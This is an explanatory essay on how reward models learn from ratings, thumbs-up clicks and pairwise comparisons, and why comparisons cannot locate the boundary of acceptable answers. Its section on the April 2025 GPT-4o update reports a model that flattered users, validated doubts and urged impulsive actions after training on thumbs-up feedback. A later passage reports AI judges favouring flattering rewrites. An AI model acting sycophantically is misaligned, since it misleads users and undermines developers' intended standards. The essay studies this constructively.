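In practice the developer knows neither the scores nor the cut points, and estimates both by finding the values that make the observed ratings most probable. As with comparisons, the scores are known only up to an added constant, but here the same constant is added to the cut points. Whatever the constant is, B stays 0.5 above c₄, and the developer needs only that distance to tell whether B passes.

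So ratings can locate a boundary if somebody has specified which cut point it is. If the instructions define 4 as "acceptable, with minor faults" and 3 as "needs correction before anyone relies on it", the boundary is c₄, between B and C. If they define 3 as the lowest acceptable rating, the boundary is c₃ and C passes. If they only define 1 as terrible and 5 as excellent, the model fits the ratings just as well, but any of the four cut points could be the boundary. Further analysis of the ratings can't identify which one, because the raters never indicated which responses were acceptable. Similarly, a slider rating of 60 out of 100 is a verdict only if the rater knew where on the slider "acceptable" began.

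Even if the instructions say that acceptable responses get at least 4, a developer who uses regression will reject some acceptable responses if the pass mark for predicted ratings is also 4. B would fail because the occasional 1 or 2 pulls its average down to 3.7, although 62% of its ratings are 4 or more. With these cut points, a response exactly on the boundary has an average rating of about 3.4, so that should be the pass mark.

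### Inferring boundaries from proportions

*Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2024) collects ratings of simulated robots rather than chatbots. A rater watches a clip of a robot's movement and puts it in one of n classes, such as "bad" and "good". The method then sets the boundaries between classes by counting.

1. The reward model predicts the total reward of every rated clip. The method rescales these predictions so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1.
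2. It counts how many clips the rater put in each class.
3. It sorts the clips by predicted reward and places the boundaries so that each class contains as many clips as the rater put there.
4. It uses the boundaries to calculate how probable each of the rater's labels is, and adjusts the reward model to make those labels more probable.

For a clip with rescaled reward R, the probability of class i is proportional to exp(−k(R − B_i)(R − B_(i+1))), where B_i and B_(i+1) are the lower and upper boundaries of the class and k reflects how consistent the rater is. With only two classes, separated by a boundary B, this simplifies to P(good) = σ(k(R − B)), which is the ordered-category model with a single cut point.

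The four painkiller responses have rescaled scores of 1 for A, 0.71 for B, 0.43 for C and 0 for D. If a rater calls two of them bad, the method puts the boundary halfway between the second- and third-lowest scores, at 0.57, which corresponds to a latent score of 0. The boundary is the same even if the rater calls D and B bad and accepts C, because the method uses only the number of bad responses. The mismatch between those labels and the scores appears in step 4, where training lowers B's score and raises C's.

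A stricter rater who accepts only A gets a higher boundary, at 0.86. White and colleagues intend the boundary to vary between raters, since people may use the classes in very different proportions. Whether a reward model should keep or correct a rater's strictness is a separate question. But the boundary also depends on which responses are in the set. Without D, C would have the lowest score, and the boundary between C and B would move from 0.57 to 0.25. A developer who still used 0.57 for this smaller set would reject B.

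The counting also doesn't define "good". In their study of 20 people, White and colleagues used two classes and showed participants sample videos of desired and undesired behaviour in place of written instructions. The robots trained on ratings performed about as well as those trained on comparisons, or better, and participants found rating less demanding. They gave about 14 ratings a minute, against 8.7 comparisons, but each comparison covers two clips, so they judged more clips per minute when comparing. The clips lasted a second or two, so it's hard to know whether the difference in effort would be similar for a long answer about medicines.

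In one test of how many classes a rating scale should have, one of the researchers rated clips of a running robot using between two and eight classes. Training went better with three to seven classes than with two or eight. The researchers suggest that people struggle to give each class a clear meaning when there are too many. The test had only one rater and three runs per setting, so it's weak evidence against a 0 to 100 slider, though the explanation seems plausible.

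### Moving the bar

Rose, White and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied the effect of moving the boundary between ratings. They replaced the human rater with a program that rated each clip by comparing its true reward with fixed thresholds. For the running robot, they set the top of the rating scale at 15, 20, 25 or 30 and divided the range equally among two or six classes. With two classes, the threshold for "good" was therefore 7.5, 10, 12.5 or 15.

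With the original probability formula, the robot learned best when the top of the scale was 25 for two classes and 20 for six. With a second formula, based on the distance between a clip's reward and the middle of each class, 15 worked best for both, and performance varied less across the settings. So the same robot, with the same true reward, learned differently depending on how strict the simulated rater was and on the formula used to interpret the ratings.

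The experiment covered one robot, with five runs for each setting, and the researchers call the paper a work in progress. Any such experiment is also limited in what it can show about acceptability. Rose and colleagues looked for the threshold that makes training work best, but a developer of a medical chatbot needs the one that separates safe answers from unsafe ones, and there's no reason to expect the two to match. If nearly every early response is unsafe, a strict and correct threshold might give almost all of them the same label and teach the reward model very little.

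In *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings*, Wu, White and colleagues (2025) object that the loss in rating-based reinforcement learning treats the rating classes as unrelated, although a rating of 3 is closer to 4 than to 1. This is true of an ordinary classifier, but the objection seems too strong here, because the classes are ordered along a single score. If a response's score falls in the range for 4, the formula already gives a label of 1 a lower probability than a label of 3, at least when the classes are equally wide. Still, their method, which trains on classification and regression together with learned weights for each, consistently beat the original on six simulated control tasks, again with synthetic ratings.

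Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) raise a more serious objection in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*. They argue that the original loss draws the predicted rewards of all clips in a class towards the middle of that class's range. (With two classes, the formula pushes them towards the ends of the scale instead.) Either way, the loss suppresses differences between clips with the same rating, and they prove that the reward function the rater has in mind may not minimise it. Their alternative, R4, needs no class boundaries. It takes one clip from each class, ranks the clips by predicted reward and penalises any mismatch between rank and class.

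This probably gives a better ranking, but as with training on comparisons, R4 doesn't learn where the boundary is. The developer can find it afterwards by checking at what score the clips' labels change from "bad" to "good", which isn't possible with comparisons.

Kharyal and colleagues also let the eight participants in their own study choose how many classes to use, and the number ranged from 4 to 12. R4 still outperformed the older method on both tasks, so this freedom did little harm to the ranking, but it would badly harm a shared boundary because the third class out of 4 presumably doesn't mean the same thing as the third out of 12.

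### When ratings pile up

Raters often leave much of a scale unused. In *IntelliAsk*, Sharma, Vats and colleagues (2026) wanted to train a language model to ask better questions about scientific papers. In a pilot, they rated questions from 1 to 5 for effort, evidence and grounding in the paper. A quarter of the way through, over 85% of the ratings were 1 or 5. They then replaced the scale with a yes or no for each quality.

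The raters were the researchers, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the extreme ratings. Many of them may have been deserved. The study mixed questions by human reviewers with questions by language models, and one of the models later averaged 0.05 points out of 3 on the yes-or-no version. It's also possible that nobody had a clear idea what separates a 2 from a 3.

A developer can still find the boundary when ratings bunch at both ends of the scale. If A and B get 5s and C and D get 1s, the boundary must lie between B and C. But the developer can't tell how far each response is from the boundary. B and C are the responses a pharmacist should review, and their ratings make them look as clear-cut as A and D.

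Bunching at one end is worse for locating the boundary. In the robot studies, ratings pile up at the bottom because a robot that has just started to learn does almost everything badly. White and colleagues and Wu and colleagues warn that this imbalance can harm the reward model. A good chatbot's ratings could pile up at the top, even with perfectly fair raters. With the cut points above, a response with a latent score of 3 gets a 5 about 88% of the time, and one with a latent score of 4 gets a 5 about 95% of the time. Fewer than one in twenty ratings of either response would fall below 4. A developer could collect thousands of such ratings and learn little about where acceptable behaviour ends, because hardly any of the responses are near that point. The remedy is to have people rate more borderline responses, which are rare in a random sample of a good model's output.

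Ratings of borderline responses are also the noisiest. In the example, two raters who judge B independently will disagree about 47% of the time on whether it deserves at least a 4. A developer who looks only at whether each rating reaches 4 needs about 60 ratings to show with 95% confidence that B is above the boundary, but usually fewer than ten for A. Training a reward model doesn't require 60 ratings of every response, because the model can pool evidence from similar responses, but a handful of ratings per response won't settle which side of the boundary a borderline response is on.

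In *SoliReward*, which covers reward models that judge generated videos, Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025) argue against five-level scales. They argue that a rater who hesitates between 3 and 4 has to choose one, so the label hides the hesitation and creates a gap between two videos that are nearly alike. As evidence they cite VideoScore, an earlier project with a multi-level scale, which reported a Fleiss' kappa below 0.1 in one trial, barely better than chance agreement. Lian and colleagues blame the borderline cases, but they didn't test this, because their experiment compared pass-or-fail labels with comparisons and didn't include a five-level scale. Vague instructions could have produced the same low agreement. Pass-or-fail labels also leave some room for hesitation, though they reduce the boundaries where it can occur from four to one.

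### What a thumbs-up records

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating has the form of the simplest boundary judgement, with two categories and one cut point. The buttons don't define "acceptable", so a user may click thumbs-up because the answer was correct or because it was pleasant to read.

OpenAI encountered this difference in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, made it noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company finished rolling out the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it on April 28.

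The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and acknowledges that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". OpenAI's earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blames too much focus on short-term feedback and describes the resulting responses as "overly supportive but disingenuous".

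The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested by itself. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that removed only the thumbs data, so it would be wrong to say that the thumbs alone caused the problem. The episode is better evidence that users can approve of responses that break the developer's own rules. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, yet the users who tried the new model in a small test before launch seemed to like it.

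That test was unlikely to catch the problem because it measured users' responses partly through the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback that had gone into training. If users tend to click thumbs-up for agreeable answers, a model trained on those clicks will also score better on a test that counts them. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company launched it anyway because users had reacted positively, and later called this the wrong decision.

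A stricter cut point, such as counting a response as acceptable only if 90% of its clicks are thumbs-up, probably wouldn't have helped. Suppose a heavy drinker asks about painkillers and hopes to hear that there's nothing to worry about. Response D, which calls any amount of alcohol harmless, may please this user more than response A, which explains the risk. If so, D gets a larger share of thumbs-up than A, and no cut point can accept A while rejecting D. The user may also have no way of knowing, when they click, that D is wrong.

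Thumbs-down clicks may be more useful for finding a boundary. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A developer could send those responses to trained raters, who judge them against a written standard. Some will be correct answers that the user didn't want to hear. Sycophantic answers will mostly be missing, because the people who received them had little reason to complain.

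## What does a pairwise comparison record, and why does it leave the boundary out?

Ratings and thumbs-up clicks depend on how strictly each person uses the scale. A pairwise comparison avoids this problem because the rater only has to say which of two responses is better. A harsh rater and a generous one can both pick response A, which explains the risk of mixing painkillers and alcohol, over response B, a one-line warning. But neither rater's label shows whether they would have accepted both, only A, or neither. Collecting more comparisons won't show this either, because of the mathematics used to turn choices into scores.

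### From handwriting to reward scores

The psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), wanted to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of a sample of handwriting. He supposed that the excellence a person perceives in a sample fluctuates from one occasion to the next. Someone who compares the same two samples many times will therefore not always pick the same one, and the proportion of times they pick the first shows how far apart the two are. In the simplest version of his law,

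S₁ − S₂ = 1.41 × x₁₂

where S₁ and S₂ are the positions of the two samples on the scale, and x₁₂ is the proportion converted to standard deviations on a bell curve. If the person picks the first sample 76% of the time, x₁₂ is 0.71 and the samples are 1.0 apart. The unit is the typical fluctuation in what the person perceives.

The method yields only distances between samples. To get positions, Thurstone set one sample at zero, since "the origin of the psychological scale is arbitrary". He also applied the law to the relative seriousness of offences, as he recounts in *The Measurement of Value*. Such a scale can show that one offence is much worse than another, but no point on it separates offences from permitted acts.

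Bradley and Terry proposed a similar model in 1952, which developers now use for reward models. For two responses with latent scores r₁ and r₂,

P(y₁ beats y₂) = e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

where σ is the logistic function from the rating model. (Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^r₁ gives the second form.) With the latent scores from the painkiller example, A (1.5) beats B (0.5) with probability σ(1), or 0.73, and the incomplete C (−0.5) beats the dangerous D (−2.0) with probability σ(1.5), or 0.82.

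The training loss follows from this formula. If a rater prefers response y_w to response y_l, the model gave that label a probability of σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)). Assuming that the labels are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of these terms, and training looks for the scores that make it as large as possible. It is easier to work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum, and to flip the sign so that smaller is better:

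loss = −average of log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

For the label "A beats B" the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. Had the rater picked B, it would be 1.31.

The label "A beats B" raises A's score in proportion to the slope of this loss, 1 − 0.73 = 0.27, and lowers B's score by the same amount, so their average doesn't change. In a neural network the scores share parameters, so the average can drift during training, but a higher or lower average doesn't fit the labels any better.

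### Adding 3 to every score

Take any reward model r and add an amount c(x) to each score, which may depend on the prompt but not on the response. The new scores are r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x). For any two responses to the same prompt,

r′(x, y₁) − r′(x, y₂) = r(x, y₁) + c(x) − r(x, y₂) − c(x)

= r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂).

The Bradley-Terry probability depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt therefore leaves the comparison probabilities and the training loss unchanged, even if the constant differs between prompts.

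| | Original scores | 3 added | 3 subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 4.5 | −1.5 |
| B | 0.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 |
| C | −0.5 | 2.5 | −3.5 |
| D | −2.0 | 1.0 | −5.0 |
| Chance that A beats B | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Chance that C beats D | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Acceptable if the boundary is 0 | A and B | All four | None |

Collecting more comparisons wouldn't help the developer choose between the three columns, because any set of comparisons is equally probable under all of them. The developer may know that D is dangerous and rule out the second column, but then the boundary comes from the developer's own judgement of D.

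The constant c(x) can differ between prompts, so fixing it for one prompt doesn't fix it for another. *ResponseRank* (2025), which proposes a method for learning preference strength, notes that the scores of two items can be meaningfully compared only if similar training comparisons connect them.

In practice, a reward model is a single network that predicts scores from text, with no separate constant fitted for each prompt. Developers train such a network because a response typically appears in only one comparison, which is too little data to estimate its score separately. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) contrasts this with a public chatbot arena, where 130 language models took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons. Because the same network scores responses to every prompt, similar prompts will probably get similar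 constants. This may make scores more comparable between prompts than the proof implies, but the labels don't guarantee it.

### Why severity and the boundary disappear together

Severity is a rater's stable tendency to judge more strictly or more leniently than others. Sun and colleagues give a model of raters that shows why it drops out of comparisons. Each rater perceives a response's latent score minus a bias, b, which can depend on the rater and the response. The rater prefers the first response when

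r₁ − b₁ > r₂ − b₂.

Suppose the bias is the sum of the rater's severity, s, which is the same for both responses, and a remainder that varies between them. Then s cancels when the rater compares the two responses. This gives the Bradley-Terry model if the difference between the remainders follows a logistic distribution, and Thurstone's model if it follows a normal distribution. Thurstone had already noticed a similar effect within one person, since a judge in a generous mood perceives more excellence in both samples.

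For example, a nurse with a severity of 2 would perceive A at −0.5 and the rest lower, and would reject all four responses. An office worker with a severity of −1 would perceive C at 0.5 and D at −1, and would reject only D. Both would still prefer A to B with probability 0.73 and C to D with probability 0.82. A developer can therefore pool their comparisons without working out who is stricter, which is an advantage over ratings.

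Now suppose each rater gives a verdict on a single response instead. With a boundary at b(x), the rater accepts the response when

r(x, y) − s ≥ b(x), that is, when r(x, y) ≥ b(x) + s.

The verdict depends on the sum of the boundary and the rater's severity. Making the boundary stricter by 2 has the same effect as using a rater who is stricter by 2, so one rater's verdicts can't separate the two. A comparison contains neither, because subtracting one perceived score from the other removes whatever the two responses have in common, including the rater's severity and the boundary for that prompt. The subtraction that removes severity, which is the main strength of comparisons, therefore also causes their main limit, the loss of the boundary. A developer who wants labels that contain the boundary has to accept that they will also contain severity, and deal with it in some other way.

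A rater's severity cancels out of a comparison only if it applies equally to both responses. A rater who is strict about missing warnings in particular might mark C down by 2 and leave B alone, which would widen the gap between B and C. Thurstone also pointed out that an unusually fine sample can make its neighbour look worse, which exaggerates the distance between them, though he thought the effect was slight for complex things such as handwriting. Comparisons from different raters are therefore easier to pool than ratings, but they are not perfectly interchangeable.

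### Ties and degrees of preference

Thurstone's law assumed that the judge always picks one of the two. If raters may also call two responses equal, a model proposed by Rao and Kupper in 1967 extends the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r₁ − r₂ − log λ)

Here λ is at least 1 and controls how often ties occur. A rater picks the first response only if its perceived lead exceeds log λ. With λ = 2, A beats B 58% of the time and the two tie 27% of the time.

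A tie therefore indicates that two responses have similar scores, but not whether both are near the top of the scale or near the bottom. The formula still contains only the difference between the scores, so two wordings of D tie as readily as two wordings of A.

Graded preferences add more detail about distance. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, note that the developers of Llama 3 asked raters for four degrees of preference, from "significantly better" to "marginally better". In training, the developers merged the top two degrees and threw away the rest. Liu, Pan and colleagues instead turn each label into a number Z between 0 and 1, for example 1 for "better", 0.75 for "slightly better" and 0.5 for "same". With d for the difference between the two scores, the loss for one pair is

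−Z × log σ(d) − (1 − Z) × log σ(−d).

The loss is smallest when σ(d) = Z, where d is the gap between the two scores and Z is the label's target value. "Same" pulls the scores together, and "slightly better" pulls them towards a gap of log 3, or about 1.1. A plain "better" always pushes them further apart, so only other labels limit the gap.

The size of the gap depends on the percentage someone chooses for "slightly better". The paper's suggested instructions for raters use 75%, which gives a gap of 1.1, and its experiments use 80%, which gives 1.4. The conference page for *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* uses 60% as an example, which gives 0.4.

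The theory behind the method requires that, for every pair, the average label equal the share of the population that prefers the first response. If 80% of people prefer A to B, this condition holds when 60% of labels are "better" (scored 1) and 40% are "same" (scored 0.5), since 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Liu, Pan and colleagues call the condition the wisdom of the crowd, after a competition in which 787 guesses of an ox's weight averaged 1,197 pounds, one pound less than its actual weight.

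They argue that the condition is no stricter than the usual assumption about two-way choices, but it seems stricter when labels are graded. When raters are a random sample and have only two options, the average label is the share who picked the first response, so the condition holds almost by definition. With graded labels, it can fail even if every rater is honest. Suppose everybody finds A slightly better than B. Then 100% of people prefer A, but the average label is 0.75, because each label records how strong a rater's preference is rather than how many people share it. Liu, Pan and colleagues' proposed instructions address this by defining "slightly better" to mean that 75% of people would prefer the first response. But a rater who follows them is predicting other people's choices, much as in Krupka and Weber's method, without being paid for correct predictions.

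Under this condition the researchers prove that finer labels never increase the Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a class of models can fit random noise. Lower complexity means that a reward model trained on limited data should do better on new pairs. They also prove that graded and two-way labels give the same expected loss for every reward model. So with unlimited data, both kinds of label would favour the same scores, with the same unknown constants. Graded labels let a reward model learn distances from fewer examples, but they add no information about acceptability beyond what two-way choices provide.

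The experiments used a large reward model in place of the raters. It calculated the probability that one response was better than the other, and the researchers used that probability to sample labels with two, three or five options. They then trained two small language models as reward models and tested them on RewardBench.

| Labels | Accuracy, Llama 3.2 1B | Accuracy, Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
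| Two options | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three options | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five options | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| The exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the gain from adding options came from the first extra one, "same". The researchers drew the labels in a way that guaranteed their condition, so the experiment shows how much graded labels help if the condition holds, but not whether people's labels satisfy it.

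A second experiment kept the number of pairs at 32,768 and varied the share of ties. When a quarter of the pairs were ties, accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset rose by about one point for both models, but results on RewardBench were mixed. When every pair was a tie, accuracy fell to chance or below. A model can fit all those labels perfectly by giving every response the same score. The loss is the same whether that score is 0 or 10, so training only on ties between dangerous answers would produce the same reward model as training only on ties between excellent ones.

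Even a strong preference doesn't show that the less preferred response is unacceptable. A rater might call A "significantly better" than D because D is bad, or because A is outstanding and D is merely adequate. *ResponseRank* makes the general point that even when a method learns the strength of each preference exactly, it determines the scores only up to an added constant. A developer could tell raters to reserve "significantly better" for pairs in which the other response is unacceptable. The label would then locate the boundary, but only because it would include a verdict on a single response. The developer could collect that verdict more explicitly by letting raters reject both responses.

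### Putting the average at zero

Statisticians usually choose a value for the unknown constant. The Bradley-Terry model is identifiable only up to an additive constant, as *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) puts it, so *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) requires the scores to sum to zero. Developers of reward models do something similar. *ToolRM* (2025), which covers reward models for language models that call external tools, adds a term to the training objective to keep rewards centred on zero.

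A centred score of zero marks the average of whatever responses the developer used, and that average can lie on either side of the boundary. This makes it easy to misread a positive score as "good" and a negative one as "bad". Suppose the language model writes only A and B. Their average is 1.0, so centring gives A a score of 0.5 and B a score of −0.5, even though B is acceptable. If the model writes only C and D, their average is −1.25, and C gets 0.75 even though it is unacceptable.

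*Poolwise* tested how centring affects the selection of responses from many prompts at once. The researchers centred the scores of six existing reward models by subtracting from each score the average score of other, separately generated responses to the same prompt, which left the ranking within each prompt unchanged. They then selected the top-scoring 30% of all responses. Without centring, the selected responses had an average human helpfulness rating of 3.20 to 3.33 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. Centring lowered the average for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points.

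This result counts against reading the proof to mean that differences between prompts are noise. Three of the six models had learned from pairwise comparisons, and two of these lost the most from centring. Although the comparisons had left their constants free, those constants evidently carried some information about quality. This is probably because a network trained on many prompts learns general signs of a good answer and applies them to every prompt.

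However, scores that carry some information about the boundary may still not locate it dependably. When the researchers chose a score threshold that kept 30% of the responses in one part of the HelpSteer dataset, the same threshold kept 46 to 60% of the responses in *HelpSteer2* for five of the six models. The *HelpSteer2* responses may simply have been better. Thresholds set to limit the share of poor responses transferred fairly well for four of the models, which supports this explanation. But a developer who has only the scores can't tell whether the responses have improved or the scale has moved.

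*Poolwise* also trained new reward models with and without information about each prompt's average rating. At the larger of two model sizes, the version without it ranked responses to the same prompt slightly more accurately (76.1% against 75.3%), but the responses it selected across prompts were rated 0.12 points lower. A developer who compared the two versions by their accuracy on pairs would have chosen the one that was worse at selecting across prompts.

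### Winners and losers as separate labels

Sun and colleagues question whether reward modelling needs the Bradley-Terry model. Best-of-N selection depends only on the order of the scores, so any method that gets the order right is sufficient. Their alternative turns each comparison into two training examples, with the winner labelled 1 and the loser 0. An ordinary classifier learns to predict the label from one response at a time, and its log-odds of a win serve as the reward.

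The researchers compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 runs, with six language models and two Anthropic datasets of prompts, one on helpfulness and one on harmlessness. Existing reward models simulated the raters, and these simulated raters made more mistakes when two responses had similar scores. For each trained reward model, the researchers took the response it scored highest out of 500 and checked how highly the simulated rater scored it.

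The classifiers usually did better and held up better as the labels became noisier, with up to 38% of them wrong. The Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. Sun and colleagues suggest that a response's overall chance of winning is easier to learn from noisy data than its chance against each particular opponent. These results are a good reason to consider classifiers for ranking, although people's mistakes may be harder to learn from than a simulated rater's.

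The classifier outputs a probability for a single response, so it resembles an outcome reward model, but 0.5 means only even odds of winning. C wins 82% of the time against D and 27% of the time against B, so its score depends on its opponents. Sun and colleagues prove that the log-odds are at least r − K, where the constant K depends on the scores in the pool of opponents. Comparing responses to the same prompt makes this worse. Each pair has one winner and one loser, so half of the labels for every prompt are wins, even if every response is dangerous.

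### Comparing answers to different questions

The same study paired responses to different prompts, so the simulated rater might choose between an answer about painkillers and one about wine. Reward models trained on these comparisons picked better responses than those trained on comparisons between responses to the same prompt.

To find out why, the researchers generated ten responses per prompt and built two artificial datasets. The first used the two middling responses to each prompt. Comparisons within a prompt often failed to produce a useful reward model, and adding comparisons across prompts helped a lot. The second used the best and worst responses to each prompt, and mixing prompts made little difference. On average, two randomly chosen responses to a prompt differed in score by about as much as the two middling ones, so ordinary comparison data may often lack contrast.

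Comparisons across prompts also limit how the scores can shift without changing the predicted choices. If raters compare painkiller answers with wine answers, adding 3 to the painkiller scores alone changes the predictions. With enough such links between prompts, the only remaining unknown is a single constant added to every score. In principle, the developer could then find the boundary with accept-or-reject labels for a few prompts and apply it to the rest. This requires acceptable behaviour to start at the same score for every prompt, which is doubtful if a wine answer can be much vaguer than a medical one and still be acceptable.

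The experiment can't show whether these links would be sound. The simulated rater scores every response, so it always gives a definite result when comparing a response about painkillers with one about wine. If it learned its scores from comparisons within prompts, that result depends partly on a constant for each prompt that training never fixed. Picking the best of 500 responses to one prompt wouldn't reveal the problem, because all 500 share the same constant, which cancels again.

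A person might find the question odd, or might decide by asking which answer fails its user more badly. In that case, the choice would depend partly on where the person draws the boundary for each prompt, and the comparison would record how far each answer is from an acceptable one. Sun and colleagues didn't test this with human raters.

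## Do ratings and comparisons of the same responses agree?

The usual models of ratings and comparisons both assume that each response has a single latent score. If so, a rater who gives response A a 6 and response B a 5 should also pick A when comparing the two. Developers rely on this whenever they turn ratings into comparisons. Lambert describes one such recipe, used for the UltraFeedback dataset, which pairs the highest-rated response to a prompt with a randomly chosen lower-rated one.

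Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, tested whether the two formats agree. They had Alpaca-7B, a small language model, write five responses to each of about 5,200 instructions. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored responses one at a time from 1 to 7 and, in separate queries, compared pairs of responses to the same instruction. For 500 of these pairs, the researchers also collected both kinds of label from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Thirteen people gave the ratings and a different thirteen made the comparisons. To check agreement, the researchers converted each pair of ratings into a choice and matched it against the direct comparison. A response rated 6 beat one rated 5, for example, and two responses rated 6 tied.

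The two formats gave different results for 59.4% of the pairs labelled by humans and 58% of about 42,000 pairs labelled by GPT-3.5-Turbo. (The paper's introduction swaps these two figures by mistake, but its tables are clear.) In a smaller test with GPT-4, the results differed for 50% of pairs. These totals include both pairs with opposite winners under the two formats and pairs with a tie under only one.

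| | People | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Same result in both formats | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| Tie in one format, winner in the other | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

So most of the disagreement is about ties, which ratings produce easily. About 80% of responses scored above 4, so a good response and a slightly better one often got the same number, whereas people filling in the comparison form were told to use the "equal" option sparingly. AI raters' scores also bunch together. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), preferred responses nearly always scored high, often above 8 out of 10, and rejected ones scored only slightly lower.

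Counting only opposite winners, though, makes the formats look more compatible than they are, because a pair with a tie in either format can't have opposite winners. Among pairs with a winner in both formats, the winners differed 34% of the time for people and 38% of the time for GPT-3.5-Turbo, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance given how often each format produced ties and wins, is about 0.11 for people and 0.06 for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

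Some of the human disagreement between ratings and comparisons must come from using different raters, not from changing the format. Bansal and colleagues measured agreement within the comparison format by checking one person's choice against the majority of three others, with full credit for a match and half credit if only one side recorded a tie, and found 62.7%. Scoring ratings against comparisons in the same way gives 63.1%, so people agreed across the two formats about as well as they agreed within one. The format could still have a modest effect, because the cross-format figure combines three people's labels on each side, which should make both sides less noisy. Even when the same raters repeated a comparison in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), they chose the same side only 68% of the time.

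GPT-3.5-Turbo's labels are better evidence that the format matters, because one model gave both kinds of label and the researchers had set its randomness to the minimum. But the researchers asked for every comparison twice, with the responses in both orders, and recorded a tie whenever the model changed its answer, which happened for 47% of pairs. These ties show that the model was sensitive to the order, but they are weak evidence that the responses were equally good. Some newer models are also sensitive to order. *Think Before You Score* (2026), which covers reward models for generated images, reports that Qwen3.5-9B gave inconsistent answers for 54.7% of pairs when the order was reversed.

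### Seeing one response or two

Ratings and comparisons differ in both the kind of answer the rater gives and the number of responses the rater sees. Bansal and colleagues separated the two by keeping the 1 to 7 scale but showing raters both responses together and asking them to score each one. These side-by-side scores disagreed with the separate scores for 58% of 500 pairs, about as often as the comparisons did. This suggests that seeing a second response changes the judgement even when the scale stays the same. Fresh raters repeating the separate ratings would also have disagreed with the first set on some pairs, and the result would be more convincing if the researchers had measured how often.

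For a small subset of pairs, the researchers asked people to explain their labels. One instruction was to write a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words that mentioned PersonX and PersonY once each. Neither response contained a blank. Two of the three people who compared the responses preferred the second. One of them said it managed "to make a riddle out of it" and found the other response boring. The people who scored the responses separately gave the first 4, 4 and 5 and the second 2, 1 and 2, because the second repeated the names and ran far over the word limit. A developer who wanted to know whether the responses followed the rules would have learned more from the ratings.

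This is only one example, but it fits what psychologists call preference reversal, in which people choose one option and then put a higher value on the other. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets with nearly equal average winnings. One pair was a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 33% chance of winning $16, with a small loss otherwise. People often chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one when they priced each separately. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 students priced the riskier bet higher every time they had chosen the safer one. Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation was that the two tasks draw attention to different parts of a bet. A price is an amount of money, so people start from the amount they could win and adjust too little for the odds. When they choose,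 they give the odds more weight.

Something similar could happen with responses. A rater who scores a single response can check it only against the instruction, so broken rules stand out. A rater who compares two responses looks for differences and may overlook a fault they share, such as a missing blank. Whatever the two responses have in common also cancels out in the Bradley-Terry model. But comparison can also help raters notice faults. Someone who reads response C by itself may not notice that it leaves out the warning about heavy drinking, but the omission is obvious next to response A.

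Lichtenstein and Slovic could rule out carelessness because the reversals ran mostly in one direction, whereas random mistakes would run in both. The human labels in *Peering Through Preferences* don't show a clear direction like this. *Peering Through Preferences* found no sign that either format favoured longer responses or more varied vocabulary. Its abstract also describes an opposite pattern, where people rate the denser response higher but prefer accuracy when comparing. Different people worked in each format, so the data can't show one person reversing. Preference reversal could plausibly explain part of the disagreement, but nobody knows how much.

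The direction of the disagreement is clearer with AI raters. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, took pairs of chatbot responses and rewrote the losing response to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering. Four open language models then judged the pairs again. The preference flipped to the rewritten response in about 35% of cases when the models compared the two, but in only 9% when they scored them separately. Some of these flips may have been correct, because the rewriting may have improved the response. A second test avoids this problem by using pairs in which a program could verify that both responses obeyed every formatting instruction. The models were told to judge only formatting, so they should have called every pair a tie. Separate scores tied for 85% to 93% of pairs, but comparisons did so for only 2% to 7%. This shows that an AI rater can pick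 a winner based on something it was told to ignore. It doesn't show that separate scores are better in general, because a coarse scale also produces ties between responses that really differ.

### Which format should judge the result?

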